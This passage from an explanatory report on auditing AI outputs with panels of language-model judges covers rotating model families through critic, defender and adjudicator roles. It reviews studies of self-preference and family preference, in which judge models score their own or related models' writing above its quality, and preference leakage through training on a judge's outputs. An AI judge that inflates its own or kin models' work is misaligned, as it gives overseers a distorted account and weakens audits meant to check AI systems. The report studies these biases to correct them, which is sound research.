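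Researchers should save each panel auditor's independent score before any discussion. They can then report how much the discussion changed the scores. If a disputed passage goes to an adjudicator, the adjudicator should receive the passage and the critic's and defender's observations, but not their conclusions. The conclusions probably add little, since a critic's conclusion is predictable from its role.

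### Which auditor suits which role

An auditor that judges well alone may still review another's work poorly. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B factual questions containing a misleading cue. The cue was a claim that most people chose a particular answer (bandwagon), a claim that experts recommended it (authority), an irrelevant remark (distraction) or the user's own opinion (sycophancy). A second model read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer.

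GPT-4o was the best of five reviewers on the first three cues. When the cue was majority opinion, its final answers were right 88.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for Qwen alone. On sycophancy it reached only 64.0%, slightly below Qwen's own 65.5%, while Zhipu AI's GLM-5 reached 89.0%. No reviewer improved on Qwen's 95.5% for the irrelevant remark. Each figure is based on 200 questions, and Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the 25-point gap between GPT-4o and GLM-5 on sycophancy is too large for that.

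Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of the bandwagon questions correctly by itself, the best result of any model, but only 40.0% after reading Qwen's reasoning. Copying Qwen's answers can't explain the drop, because Qwen was right 83.0% of the time. Either Kimi overturned many correct answers or something in the procedure failed, and the accuracy figures aren't enough to tell which.

Wang and colleagues then used half of the questions to choose a reviewer for each cue and tested the choices on the other half. Accuracy was 88.4%, compared with 82.4% when GPT-4o reviewed everything and 80.5% with no review. Nearly all of the gain over GPT-4o came from sending the sycophancy questions to GLM-5. The method requires researchers to know in advance which bias they are dealing with.

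How well a model judges also depends on the kind of question. Among Laddha and colleagues' 16 judges, Microsoft's Phi-4 was the most accurate at marking answers right or wrong, but came ninth at scoring the quality of conversations. The conversation ranking is less certain because it was based on agreement with two larger models' scores on 80 conversations. For the invented audit, the company should use anchor items to test each family in the role it will fill, rather than rely on the family's general reputation as a judge.

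### Rotating families through the roles

Suppose the company makes family B the critic, family C the defender and family D the adjudicator for all 200 passages. On a ten-point harm scale, B's proposed marks average 6 and C's average 4. The prompts may have caused the gap, or B may be stricter than C regardless of the prompt. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Cause of the gap | B as critic | C as defender | B as defender | C as critic |
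|---|---|---|---|---|
| The role prompts | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The families | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

The company has seen only the first two columns of marks, where the predictions are identical. Role and family are confounded, meaning that the data cannot separate their effects. If the two effects simply add up, then

B's mark − C's mark = (B's strictness − C's strictness) + (critic's push − defender's push)

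This is one equation with two unknowns, the effect of family and the effect of role. Swapping the roles reverses the sign of the role effect and gives a second equation. The family effect is then half the sum of the two gaps, and the role effect is half the difference, taken as the first gap minus the second. If only the prompts are responsible, the gaps are 2 and −2, so the family effect is 0 and the role effect is 2. If only the families are responsible, both gaps are 2, so the family effect is 2 and the role effect is 0.

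With three roles, every family should fill every role. Three assignments are enough for that, but if the company rotates the families through the roles, C is always the defender when B is the critic. The pairings also matter, because the adjudicator's score depends on whose arguments it reads. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) reports that debate results vary substantially with which model fills which role. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey, describes a finding that judges tend to favour arguments from their own family. Using all six possible assignments of B, C and D lets the company separate the effects of the roles from those of the pairings.

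The company can divide its 100 requests at random among the six assignments, 16 or 17 to each. The attacked and unattacked replies to a request should go to the same assignment, so that a change of roles isn't mistaken for an effect of the attack. Each family then fills each role for about 67 passages, which is enough to detect only large differences. Running every passage through all six assignments, in fresh sessions, would give a more precise comparison but take six times as many runs.

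The same confounding arises when auditors answer different questions. If only B judges harm, only C judges coherence and only D judges truth, the audit needs just 600 answers, but the harm rate depends on one family's judgement. Having every family answer every question takes 1,800 answers and gives three judgements on each question. In a staged audit, the company can rotate which family does the screening, so that one family's blind spot doesn't always lead to the same kind of passage being removed.

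The rule for combining scores needs the same care. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that if a study changes both the team and the way its answers are combined, the results can't show which change made the difference. To find out whether a debate among B, C and D improves on a majority vote, the company should test both methods with the same three families on the same passages.

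## Self-preference: how models score their own writing

The company in the invented audit kept family A off its panel because a model may overrate its own writing. Many models score their own writing higher than that of other models. It is harder to tell how much of this is bias, because a model that writes better than the others should score itself higher.

### What counts as self-preference

Self-preference means that a judge scores its own writing more favourably than the quality of the writing warrants, beyond any generosity it shows to everyone. A judge's mark can be written as a sum:

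mark = quality + leniency + self-preference (own passages only) + noise

Suppose an auditor gives its own passages 8 on average and other models' passages 7. If the passages deserve 7 and 6, the auditor scores every passage one point too high, but its own are one point better, so it shows no self-preference. If all the passages deserve 6, it scores the other models' passages one point too high and its own two points too high, so its self-preference is one point. The auditor's scores are the same in both cases, so researchers need outside evidence of quality to tell which case applies. K-Bench used the other judges' scores as that evidence.

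Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own writing from that of people or other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, define it separately from self-preference and use "self" without claiming that a model has any idea of itself. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, or recognise it and still mark it fairly.

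When researchers know which faults a passage has, they can compare error rates instead of marks. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave judges checklists of yes-or-no requirements and looked at the requirements that each piece of writing had failed:

ratio = share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

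The ratio divides the rate at which a judge passes its own failed answers by the rate at which it passes other models' failed answers. A judge that passes 10% of both is lenient, but its ratio is 1. If it passes 15% of its own and 10% of the others', the ratio is 1.5. On computer code, where programs had already determined which tests each answer failed, GPT-5's ratio was about 20, even though 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge can reach that ratio with few mistakes, for example by passing 10% of its own failed answers and 0.5% of the others', so the ratio means little without the two rates.

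### The fine-tuning experiment of 2024

Panickssery and colleagues asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections. Each model then compared its own summary with one by another model or a person. In one prompt it had to pick the better summary, and in another it had to pick the one it had written. Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

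The team had no human ratings of which summaries were better, so they relied on disagreement between the judges. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 70% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 60% chance of being better than GPT-4's, the two figures add up to 130%. They would add up to 100% if both judges used the same standard. The actual totals were above 100%, so at least one judge in each pair departed from a shared standard, but the totals don't show which.

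The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries, using 500 articles, and both models became more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was nearly linear. It also held when the researchers trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other.

Panickssery and colleagues also trained copies of both models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length, number of vowels or readability of summaries. These copies showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, which the team took as evidence that the link did not come from something peculiar to recognition training. But a third factor that affects both measures could also explain the result. One candidate is confidence, which rose as the models learned to recognise themselves.

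The judges gave the retrained models' summaries an average score of 0.46 against the originals, where 0.5 would be a tie. This counts against another possible explanation, that training had improved the summaries and so made them both easier to recognise and more deserving of preference. Finally, the team told the judges who had written each summary, sometimes swapping the names. On one collection, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labelled with their own name. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2 on either.

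Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. The judges were also unreliable because their choices often depended on the order of the two summaries. When the order was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. The researchers averaged the results from both orders to cancel this out, but they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose initial choices depended mostly on order.

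### Separating bias from quality

Later researchers concentrated on the missing evidence of quality. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took it from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They measured

bias = share of its own human-preferred answers that the judge also chooses − share of rivals' human-preferred answers that the judge also chooses

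People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the same answer in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. They preferred the other model's answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 chose the same answer in only 118, or 42.5%. The difference between the two rates is 0.520, the largest among eight models. Chance votes may account for part of it. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so some of the 278 votes against it were probably cast by chance when its answer was just as good. The formula counts GPT-4's disagreement with such a vote as bias.

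Tasks with a checkable answer avoid this problem. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming. They looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was right and calculated two figures:

legitimate share = own right answers chosen / all own answers chosen

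harmful rate = own wrong answers chosen / all own wrong answers

Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 such pairs and wrong in 10, and the judge chooses its own answer in 88 of the 90 and 8 of the 10. It has chosen its own answer 96 times and been right in 88 of them, so its legitimate share is 92%. Its harmful rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%. A judge can therefore be right nearly every time it prefers its own answer and still prefer most of its own wrong answers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B showed a similar pattern on the mathematics problems, with a legitimate share of about 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. On mathematics and factual questions, the stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates.

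Most writing has no answer key. In place of one, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of three outside models, which they call the gold judgement:

bias = win rate the judge gives itself − win rate the gold judgement gives it

Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, 2.2 points below the 54.5% it received from the gold judgement. Comparing Qwen's figure only with Llama's, which was 50.0%, would make Qwen appear to favour itself slightly. On 100 questions that people also judged, the gold and human win rates for one model were similar, at 66% and 63%, but the two agreed about the winner only 74 times. The gold judgement is therefore better at estimating an average win rate than at picking the winner on a single question.

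By this measure, larger models were less biased. The smallest Qwen2.5 model scored 41.7 points and a model 28 times its size scored 2.1. But a very weak judge can get a high score without favouring itself. If its answers should win 8% of the time and it chooses between answers at random, it picks its own 50% of the time, and its apparent bias is 42 points.

The finding also seems to contradict the high harmful rates that Chen, Wei and colleagues found in large models. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reconciles them. Let a be the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer deserves to win, h the rate at which it chooses itself when it should lose, and l the rate at which it chooses itself when it should win. Then

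overall bias = (1 − a)h − a(1 − l)

A strong judge with a = 0.9, h = 0.8 and l = 0.98 has an overall bias of 0.08 − 0.018, or about 6 points. A weak judge with a = 0.2, h = 0.5 and l = 0.6 has an overall bias of 0.40 − 0.08, or 32 points. The strong judge's overall bias is smaller because, although it favors its own wrong answers at a higher rate, it gives far fewer of them.

### Is the judge biased or only confused?

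A high harmful rate has an innocent explanation. A judge that answered a question wrongly may not know enough to spot the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the competing answer unchanged. Their Evaluator Quality Baseline is the judge's average vote for the substitute, where a vote is the probability that the judge gives to choosing an answer:

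self-preference = average vote for its own wrong answer − average vote for another model's wrong answer

On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54.1% and other models' wrong answers about 34.1%, a self-preference of 20 points. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 30.6% and other models' wrong answers 5.1 points more, so its apparent bias disappeared in the comparison. The Qwen result comes from only 20 problems. Its 54.1% is also lower than the 86% from the earlier experiment, perhaps partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting final verdicts.

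They applied the baseline to repeats of four earlier studies, covering 37,448 pairs of answers. Only 51% of the initial findings remained statistically significant. In the body of the paper they attribute an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judges' uncertainty, which leaves 10.4% above the baseline. (The abstract attaches the 89.6% to the findings that remained significant, which doesn't fit the 10.4% in the conclusion.)

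The 2024 summarisation result was among those that did not hold up. GPT-4's vote for its own inferior summaries was lower than its vote for other models' inferior ones, by 17.8 points on one collection and 22.8 points on the other. These figures cover only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 decided which were inferior. They also don't test the fine-tuning result. Self-preference held up more clearly in large models. On factual questions, the self-preference remaining in the Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 19.3 points at 72 billion.

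The baseline depends on the substitute being as bad as the answer it replaces, but two wrong answers can contain different errors, and one may be more persuasive. When Roytburg and colleagues used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, the results were similar but less precise.

Subtracting the judge's confusion is the right way to test whether authorship matters, but that confusion can still distort an audit. The 2024 team posted a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum under the same title, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, and a reader pointed out that judging an answer partly means answering the question again. Two runs of the same model are likely to agree, even when both are wrong.

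Suppose a judge accepts half of all wrong answers to questions it cannot solve and a tenth of wrong answers to questions it can. All its own errors are on questions it cannot solve, so it accepts 50% of them. If a rival's errors are split evenly between questions the judge can and cannot solve, the judge accepts 30% of the rival's errors overall. Its self-preference is zero by Roytburg and colleagues' measure, even though it makes its own work look better than the rival's. Pombal and colleagues' ratio would be about 1.7 for this judge, although they report that self-preference remained in their data after they controlled for difficulty.

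### How common it is

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on answers of roughly equal quality. Two outside models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer to 100 everyday requests. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs that did not, in both orders:

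self-preference = share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times − share of other models' pairs in which it picks a preselected answer both times

The second share shows how often a given answer wins in both orders when the judge wrote neither answer. For LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, the shares were 0.741 and 0.434, a self-preference of 0.307. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they were 0.193 and 0.422, a self-preference of −0.229, so Claude chose its own answers less often than it would have chosen comparable answers from another model. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a self-preference close to zero.

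Yang and colleagues also tested whether more capable judges were fairer. Thirteen models picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of these, six favoured themselves and four favoured others by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. The quality of a model's own answers also had no clear relation to its bias. These results suggest that a model's ability doesn't predict whether it will judge itself fairly. They give less support to the claim, which the team sometimes makes, that stronger models are more biased.

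The finding depends on the paired answers being equal in quality. Human experts grouped a deliberately difficult sample of answers by quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. A model whose answers are slightly better than the two scorers rated them would look biased for choosing them. The results for particular tasks are less reliable. Qwen3-235B-Thinking has an overall self-preference of 0.124, which is hard to reconcile with its scores of at least 0.336 on each of the three kinds of request that make up 86% of the sample.

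*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports a wide spread around a small average self-preference. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. They then scored the selections, including their own, without knowing which model had made them. Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections an average of 4.88 out of 7 and the others' 3.79, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly.

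Chae and colleagues controlled for differences in quality and strictness, and left out two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent marks. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, with a margin of error of about 0.05. With all ten judges it was 0.181, but the average effect was not significant in an analysis that let bias vary by judge. Individual biases varied substantially, so a particular auditor may still be biased even when the average is near zero.

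In the medical results of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), by contrast, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and the effect remained after corrections for order and generosity. The paper measures bias as the difference between the rank a judge gives its own answer and the average rank outside judges give the same answer. If a judge ranks its answer second and the outsiders rank it fourth on average, the bias is two places. Comparing ranks for the same answer controls for quality, but not for differences in taste. A model that favours short answers will write short answers and rank them highly, even if it would rank anyone else's short answers just as highly.

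Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no clear effect when models considered corrections to their own drafts. The drafts had broken an instruction that a program could check, such as a ban on commas, and the program confirmed that each correction worked. The model that had written the draft accepted or rejected the correction in the same conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new one. The gap is

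gap = author's rejection rate − other model's rejection rate

so a positive gap would mean that authors defend their own work. Across 85 drafts, authors rejected 15.3% of the corrections and the other models 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7.

Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. This is more cautious than the interval taken at face value, which rules out all but a small tendency of authors to defend their drafts. The caution is justified because the gap also depends on how strict the other models were. Authors from all four families rejected 14% to 18% of corrections, but the comparison models rejected from 9% to 44%. The negative average comes from the Claude and Llama drafts, which happened to face the strictest comparison models. For the other 53 drafts, the gap averages about +3.8 points.

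Many of the effects that survived Roytburg and colleagues' baseline are also smaller than 13 points, so the two studies are compatible. Self-preference also depends on the task. Pombal and colleagues used the same set of checkable instructions and found statistically clear self-preference in only two of 12 judges, but they found much more in code. Where judges could be tested in several formats, self-preference was more severe when they compared answers in pairs than when they scored each answer by itself, as most auditing panels do.

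Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict does not reliably reduce self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it lowered the harmful rate, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results after subtracting the baseline, and some Qwen models became more biased. Reasoning may reduce a judge's confusion by helping it solve the question, without reducing any bias toward its own answer.

### Familiarity and self-recognition

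The familiarity explanation is that models favour text they find easy to predict, and their own text is usually the easiest. Researchers measure this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

A passage has a perplexity of 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one in four, and 20 if it gives every token a probability of one in twenty. Lower perplexity therefore means the text is more familiar to the model.

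Wataoka and colleagues grouped the Chatbot Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Most of the six open models they tested favored the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one more familiar to the model, and four did so more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This is the expected result if familiarity causes self-preference, because authorship should then have no additional effect. But the analysis left out GPT-4, which had shown the largest bias, because the team could not obtain its perplexity values.

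Familiarity probably explains only part of self-preference. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compares judges' choices between answers in different languages with the answers' perplexity. The correlation was about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. The judges also favoured English over Chinese when the perplexity difference was the same. The experiment tested languages rather than authorship, but it weakens the idea that familiarity alone drives judges' preferences.

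The self-recognition explanation is that a judge gives a passage a higher score because it believes the passage is its own. The best evidence that this belief can change a score comes from the second half of Chae and colleagues' experiment. They labelled each selection either "your own selection" or "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections averaged about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of their true source. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The selections contained no text written by any model, so familiar wording cannot explain the difference.

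This shows how a judge behaves when told that it is the author, not whether it can work this out during a blind audit. In the medical study, revealing the models' identities reduced self-preference by about 8%. The results may differ because "your own selection" tells a judge directly that it is the author, whereas a model's name does so only if the judge recognizes the name as its own. Hiding names did little to prevent self-preference in the medical study, so most of it must have come from something in the answers.

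A third explanation, shared belief, is that a judge prefers answers it agrees with, as Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment suggested. A model's own passage usually has familiar wording, recognisable authorship and a conclusion the model agrees with, so ordinary comparisons cannot separate the explanations. Researchers can separate them by using passages from other models, changing one feature at a time and keeping quality equal. The table shows which passages a judge would favour under each explanation.

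| Another model's passage | Familiarity | Self-recognition | Shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording the judge finds easy to predict | Yes | No | No |
| A false label naming the judge as author | No | Yes | No |
| The same conclusion the judge would reach | No | No | Yes |

The first row is the hardest to test, because a judge may mistake familiar wording for its own. Researchers would need to ask the judge in a separate session who wrote each passage, then compare its scores for passages of equal perplexity that it did and did not attribute to itself. If it favours only the passages it attributed to itself, recognition contributes to the bias. If it favours all familiar passages equally, recognition adds nothing, and the judge should also favour related models that write similarly.

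Disguising a passage's style, as Mahbub and Feng did, cannot by itself show whether a model prefers its own writing because it recognises it or because the text is familiar (has low perplexity), since rewording changes both recognition and perplexity. Repeating the 2024 fine-tuning experiment and measuring perplexity before and after training would be more informative. If training made a model better at recognising its own summaries and more inclined to prefer them, while their perplexity stayed the same, familiarity could not explain the stronger preference.

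## Family preference: how models score the writing of related models

Family preference is a judge model's tendency to score related models' writing higher than its quality warrants. If a judge favours its own writing because the wording is familiar, it should also favour models that write like it. To measure family preference, researchers have to decide which models count as related, then separate the preference from the actual quality of those models' writing and from the judge's general leniency.

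### What makes two models relatives

Most studies group models into families by developer, because that is easy to check. Pombal and colleagues count two sizes of Google's Gemma 3 as related. They add that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or learning from one another's output, and that how to measure this is an open question. Even an auditor from a different company may therefore be related to the audited model.

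Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether training on a model's output is enough to win that model's favour. Three "teachers", GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered 30,000 requests. Li and colleagues then trained copies of two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on one teacher's answers at a time. They chose versions that had not yet learned to follow instructions, since that training might already have included other models' text. Students of different teachers answered the same questions, and the teachers judged whose answers were better. For each student,

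leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − win rate from the other teacher) / (sum of the two win rates)

and the score for a pair of students is the average of their two figures. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its leakage is 20%. Both teachers judge the same answers, so a student can't get a positive figure just by being better.

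The students of GPT-4o and Gemini had a leakage score of 23.6% when both were copies of Mistral and 27.9% when both were copies of Qwen. For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% corresponds to win rates of about 62% and 38%. The students of Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%, respectively, but the students of GPT-4o and Llama scored only −0.1% and 1.7%. One possible reason is that GPT-4o and Llama favor similar answers, so training a student on either one's answers makes both judge it more favorably.

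Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers, but only for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Who wrote the student's training answers | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new requests | 22.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the requests it had learned from | 19.3% |
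| Another model from the judge's developer, in the same series | 8.9% |
| Another model from the judge's developer, in a different series | 2.8% |

By these figures, whether the student learned from the judge's text, even indirectly, matters more than whether it learned from another model by the judge's developer. The comparison does not include margins of error. The judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker than the rest, so less consistent judging may also have lowered the score.

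Leakage also depends on how the student learns. When the student learned from the teachers' choices of the better of two answers, instead of from text the teachers wrote, leakage was 5.2%. Mixing the teacher's answers with text from people or other models reduced leakage roughly in proportion to the amount of other text, and there was no clear threshold at which leakage disappeared.

Hiding names would not prevent this kind of favouritism, because the judges seem unable to recognise their own students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked them to identify those answers one at a time, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, close to guessing. The answers did contain detectable signs of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to tell the three teachers' students apart was 82.4% accurate.

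Some of these traces are stylistic. In a later test, an outside model rewrote the answers to remove their style, formatting or characteristic wording. Leakage between the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to between 9.0% and 11.2%, depending on which feature the model removed. In another test, on pairs that people had also judged, paraphrasing did not reduce the bias, so rewriting does not reliably fix it.

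### A model from one developer trained on another's outputs

An open model is hard to assign to a family when a second organisation has trained it on a third company's output. Vicuna, an early example, was built on Meta's Llama and trained on conversations with ChatGPT. Li and colleagues compared its rank on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard judged by a version of GPT-4, with its rank on LMArena, where people vote. The three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher with GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 itself ranked one place higher. Four models on two leaderboards with different questions are weak evidence, but the differences are in the same direction as the experiment's results.

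DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built a panel that treats ancestry and training data as separate kinds of relatedness. They wanted a small model that could coach dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback, and the team trained IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on up to 3,800 of them. Both coaches are thus related to Claude by training data and to their own developers' models by ancestry. Five judges scored their replies to the remaining 200 scenarios:

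| Judge | Related by ancestry to | Related by training data to |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | The Qwen coach | Neither |
| Granite-4.2-30B | The Granite coach | Neither |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Neither | Both |
| Gemma-4-31B | Neither | Neither |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Neither | Neither |

To test whether the Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's writing, DeShong and colleagues trained each coach on 1,000, 2,000 and 3,800 scenarios and compared Claude's marks with GPT-6.1 Sol's. Comparing the two coaches with each other couldn't answer this, because both were trained on Claude's writing. If Claude favours text that resembles its own, its marks should rise relative to GPT's as a coach is trained on more of that writing. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude marked the Qwen coach higher than GPT did, and the gap grew from 0.059 to 0.168. Claude also marked the Granite coach higher,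 but that gap shrank from 0.200 to 0.148. Across seven measures and two coaches, three changes clearly went in the predicted direction and six clearly went the other way. No measure showed the predicted change in both coaches.

This is weaker evidence against leakage than it seems. Claude wrote all the scenarios, even in the smallest training set, so the coaches may have picked up its style from the first 1,000 scenarios. A coach trained on another model's feedback would have been a better comparison. All five judges also scored correctness and completeness against a reference answer written by Claude. This could have made every judge favour Claude-like replies and hidden any extra favour from Claude.

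It therefore makes sense for an audit to record the developer, the base model and the source of the training data separately. A Claude auditor would be related to the Granite coach only through the source of the training data. If a researcher has to give a single answer, Li and colleagues' results suggest counting the auditor as a relative. However, developers often don't disclose their training data, so this kind of relationship often can't be checked from public information.

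### Separating family preference from quality

Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families is a misleading way to test for family preference, as Awuni and colleagues show. Their panel had four families of open-weight models, which anyone can download: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Every family judged every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. No judge scored its own answers, so the design measures preference for related models rather than self-preference.

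A family gets 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 when the judge changes its mind after the answers swap places. Its average score from a judge is that judge's support for it. Let P(j, c) be the support that judge family j gives candidate family c. Then

P(j, c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + g(j, c)

where μ is the overall mean, a(j) is the effect of the judge, b(c) is the quality of the candidate family, and g(j, c) is the interaction, meaning whatever is particular to this judge with this candidate. Family preference shows up in g(f, f), where judge and candidate both come from family f. The b terms are deviations from the average, so they add up to zero. The g terms add up to zero for each judge and for each candidate.

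In a balanced pairwise design, the judge effect disappears because no judge can favor all four families. Each comparison is worth exactly one point, so every judge's support for the families adds up to 2 and averages 0.5.

The obvious test compares the scores along one judge's row of the table:

row comparison = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other three candidates = 4/3 × [b(f) + g(f, f)]

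Because the quality terms add up to zero, the other three families average −b(f)/3, and subtracting them leaves 4/3 of b(f). The same happens with the interaction. The result therefore mixes the family's quality with the judge's favour. The alternative keeps the candidate fixed and compares the judges, going down a column:

column comparison = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges = 4/3 × g(f, f)

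The candidate's quality is now in both terms and cancels, leaving only the interaction.

The Qwen and Yi judges each gave their own family's answers 0.076 more support than the other judges did on average (the column comparison). The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, and the other judges also rated it highly, at 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, and the other judges gave it only 0.421. The row comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its average support for the other three, suggests strong favouritism by the Qwen judge (0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160) but makes the Yi judge seem impartial (0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004).

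| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Row comparison | Column comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Llama's last figure differs by 0.001 from the difference between its first two because of rounding. Qwen was the strongest family and Yi the weakest, so differences in quality exaggerated the Qwen judge's bias and hid the Yi judge's. Across the four families, the row comparison correlated at 0.95 with a separate estimate of ability.

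Both methods give the same average effect across all four families, 0.067, because the quality terms cancel. Either method can therefore give the correct average, but identifying which judge is biased requires the column comparison.

The column comparison shows that the Yi judge rates Yi more highly than the other judges do, but not which ratings are accurate. The Yi judge may overrate related models, or the other three judges may underrate them.

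### How far the result can be trusted

The overall effect is 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084), and all four family effects are statistically significant. The overall effect is also large enough to matter. It was bigger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in one snapshot of the AlpacaEval 2.0 top ten, although a gap in win rate isn't quite the same quantity.

Cancelling out a family's average quality doesn't rule out quality differences on particular prompts, so Awuni and colleagues also used human verdicts. Three people judged 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The team excluded one person under criteria fixed in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, and the model judges had complete results for 248 of those. In these pairs, sharing a family with the judge raised an answer's odds of winning by about 45%, or about 47%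 after adjusting for the human verdict. The effect should have shrunk after the adjustment if the judges had favoured relatives' answers only because they were better. However, the human verdicts were noisy, with a kappa of 0.48 between the two people.

The result held up in other checks. The effect was 0.066 in a rerun with the smaller judges at full numerical precision (the main run used compressed models). It was also positive in all 72 tested combinations of tie rules, prompts and judge sizes, ranging from 0.039 to 0.231. But it depends heavily on one judge, Qwen, and falls to 0.037 without it.

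Scoring a pair 0.5 when the judge reversed itself also lowers the estimate, because it removes any family preference on that pair. The effect was 0.211 on the pairs where the judge was consistent. This isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group in which some judges appear far more often than others.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Judges assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.69 to relatives' answers and −1.38 to other families' answers, or perplexities of about 2 and 4. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, the coefficient for sharing a family fell 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

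This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, because coefficients in this kind of model can shift when researchers add a variable, even without a causal link. Some shared feature may make related models' answers both more predictable and more appealing. The team also measured probability only over the first 400 characters. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the most predictable passages, their judges still showed self-preference on code.

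All four families date from 2024. The study used open-ended English prompts and included no closed models, such as GPT or Claude, and no code or mathematics. Even for one family, the result can change with the task. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same column comparison for feedback on stories, and found that a Qwen judge gave its own family a win rate 2.78 points lower than the other judges did.

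### Why marks need a double difference

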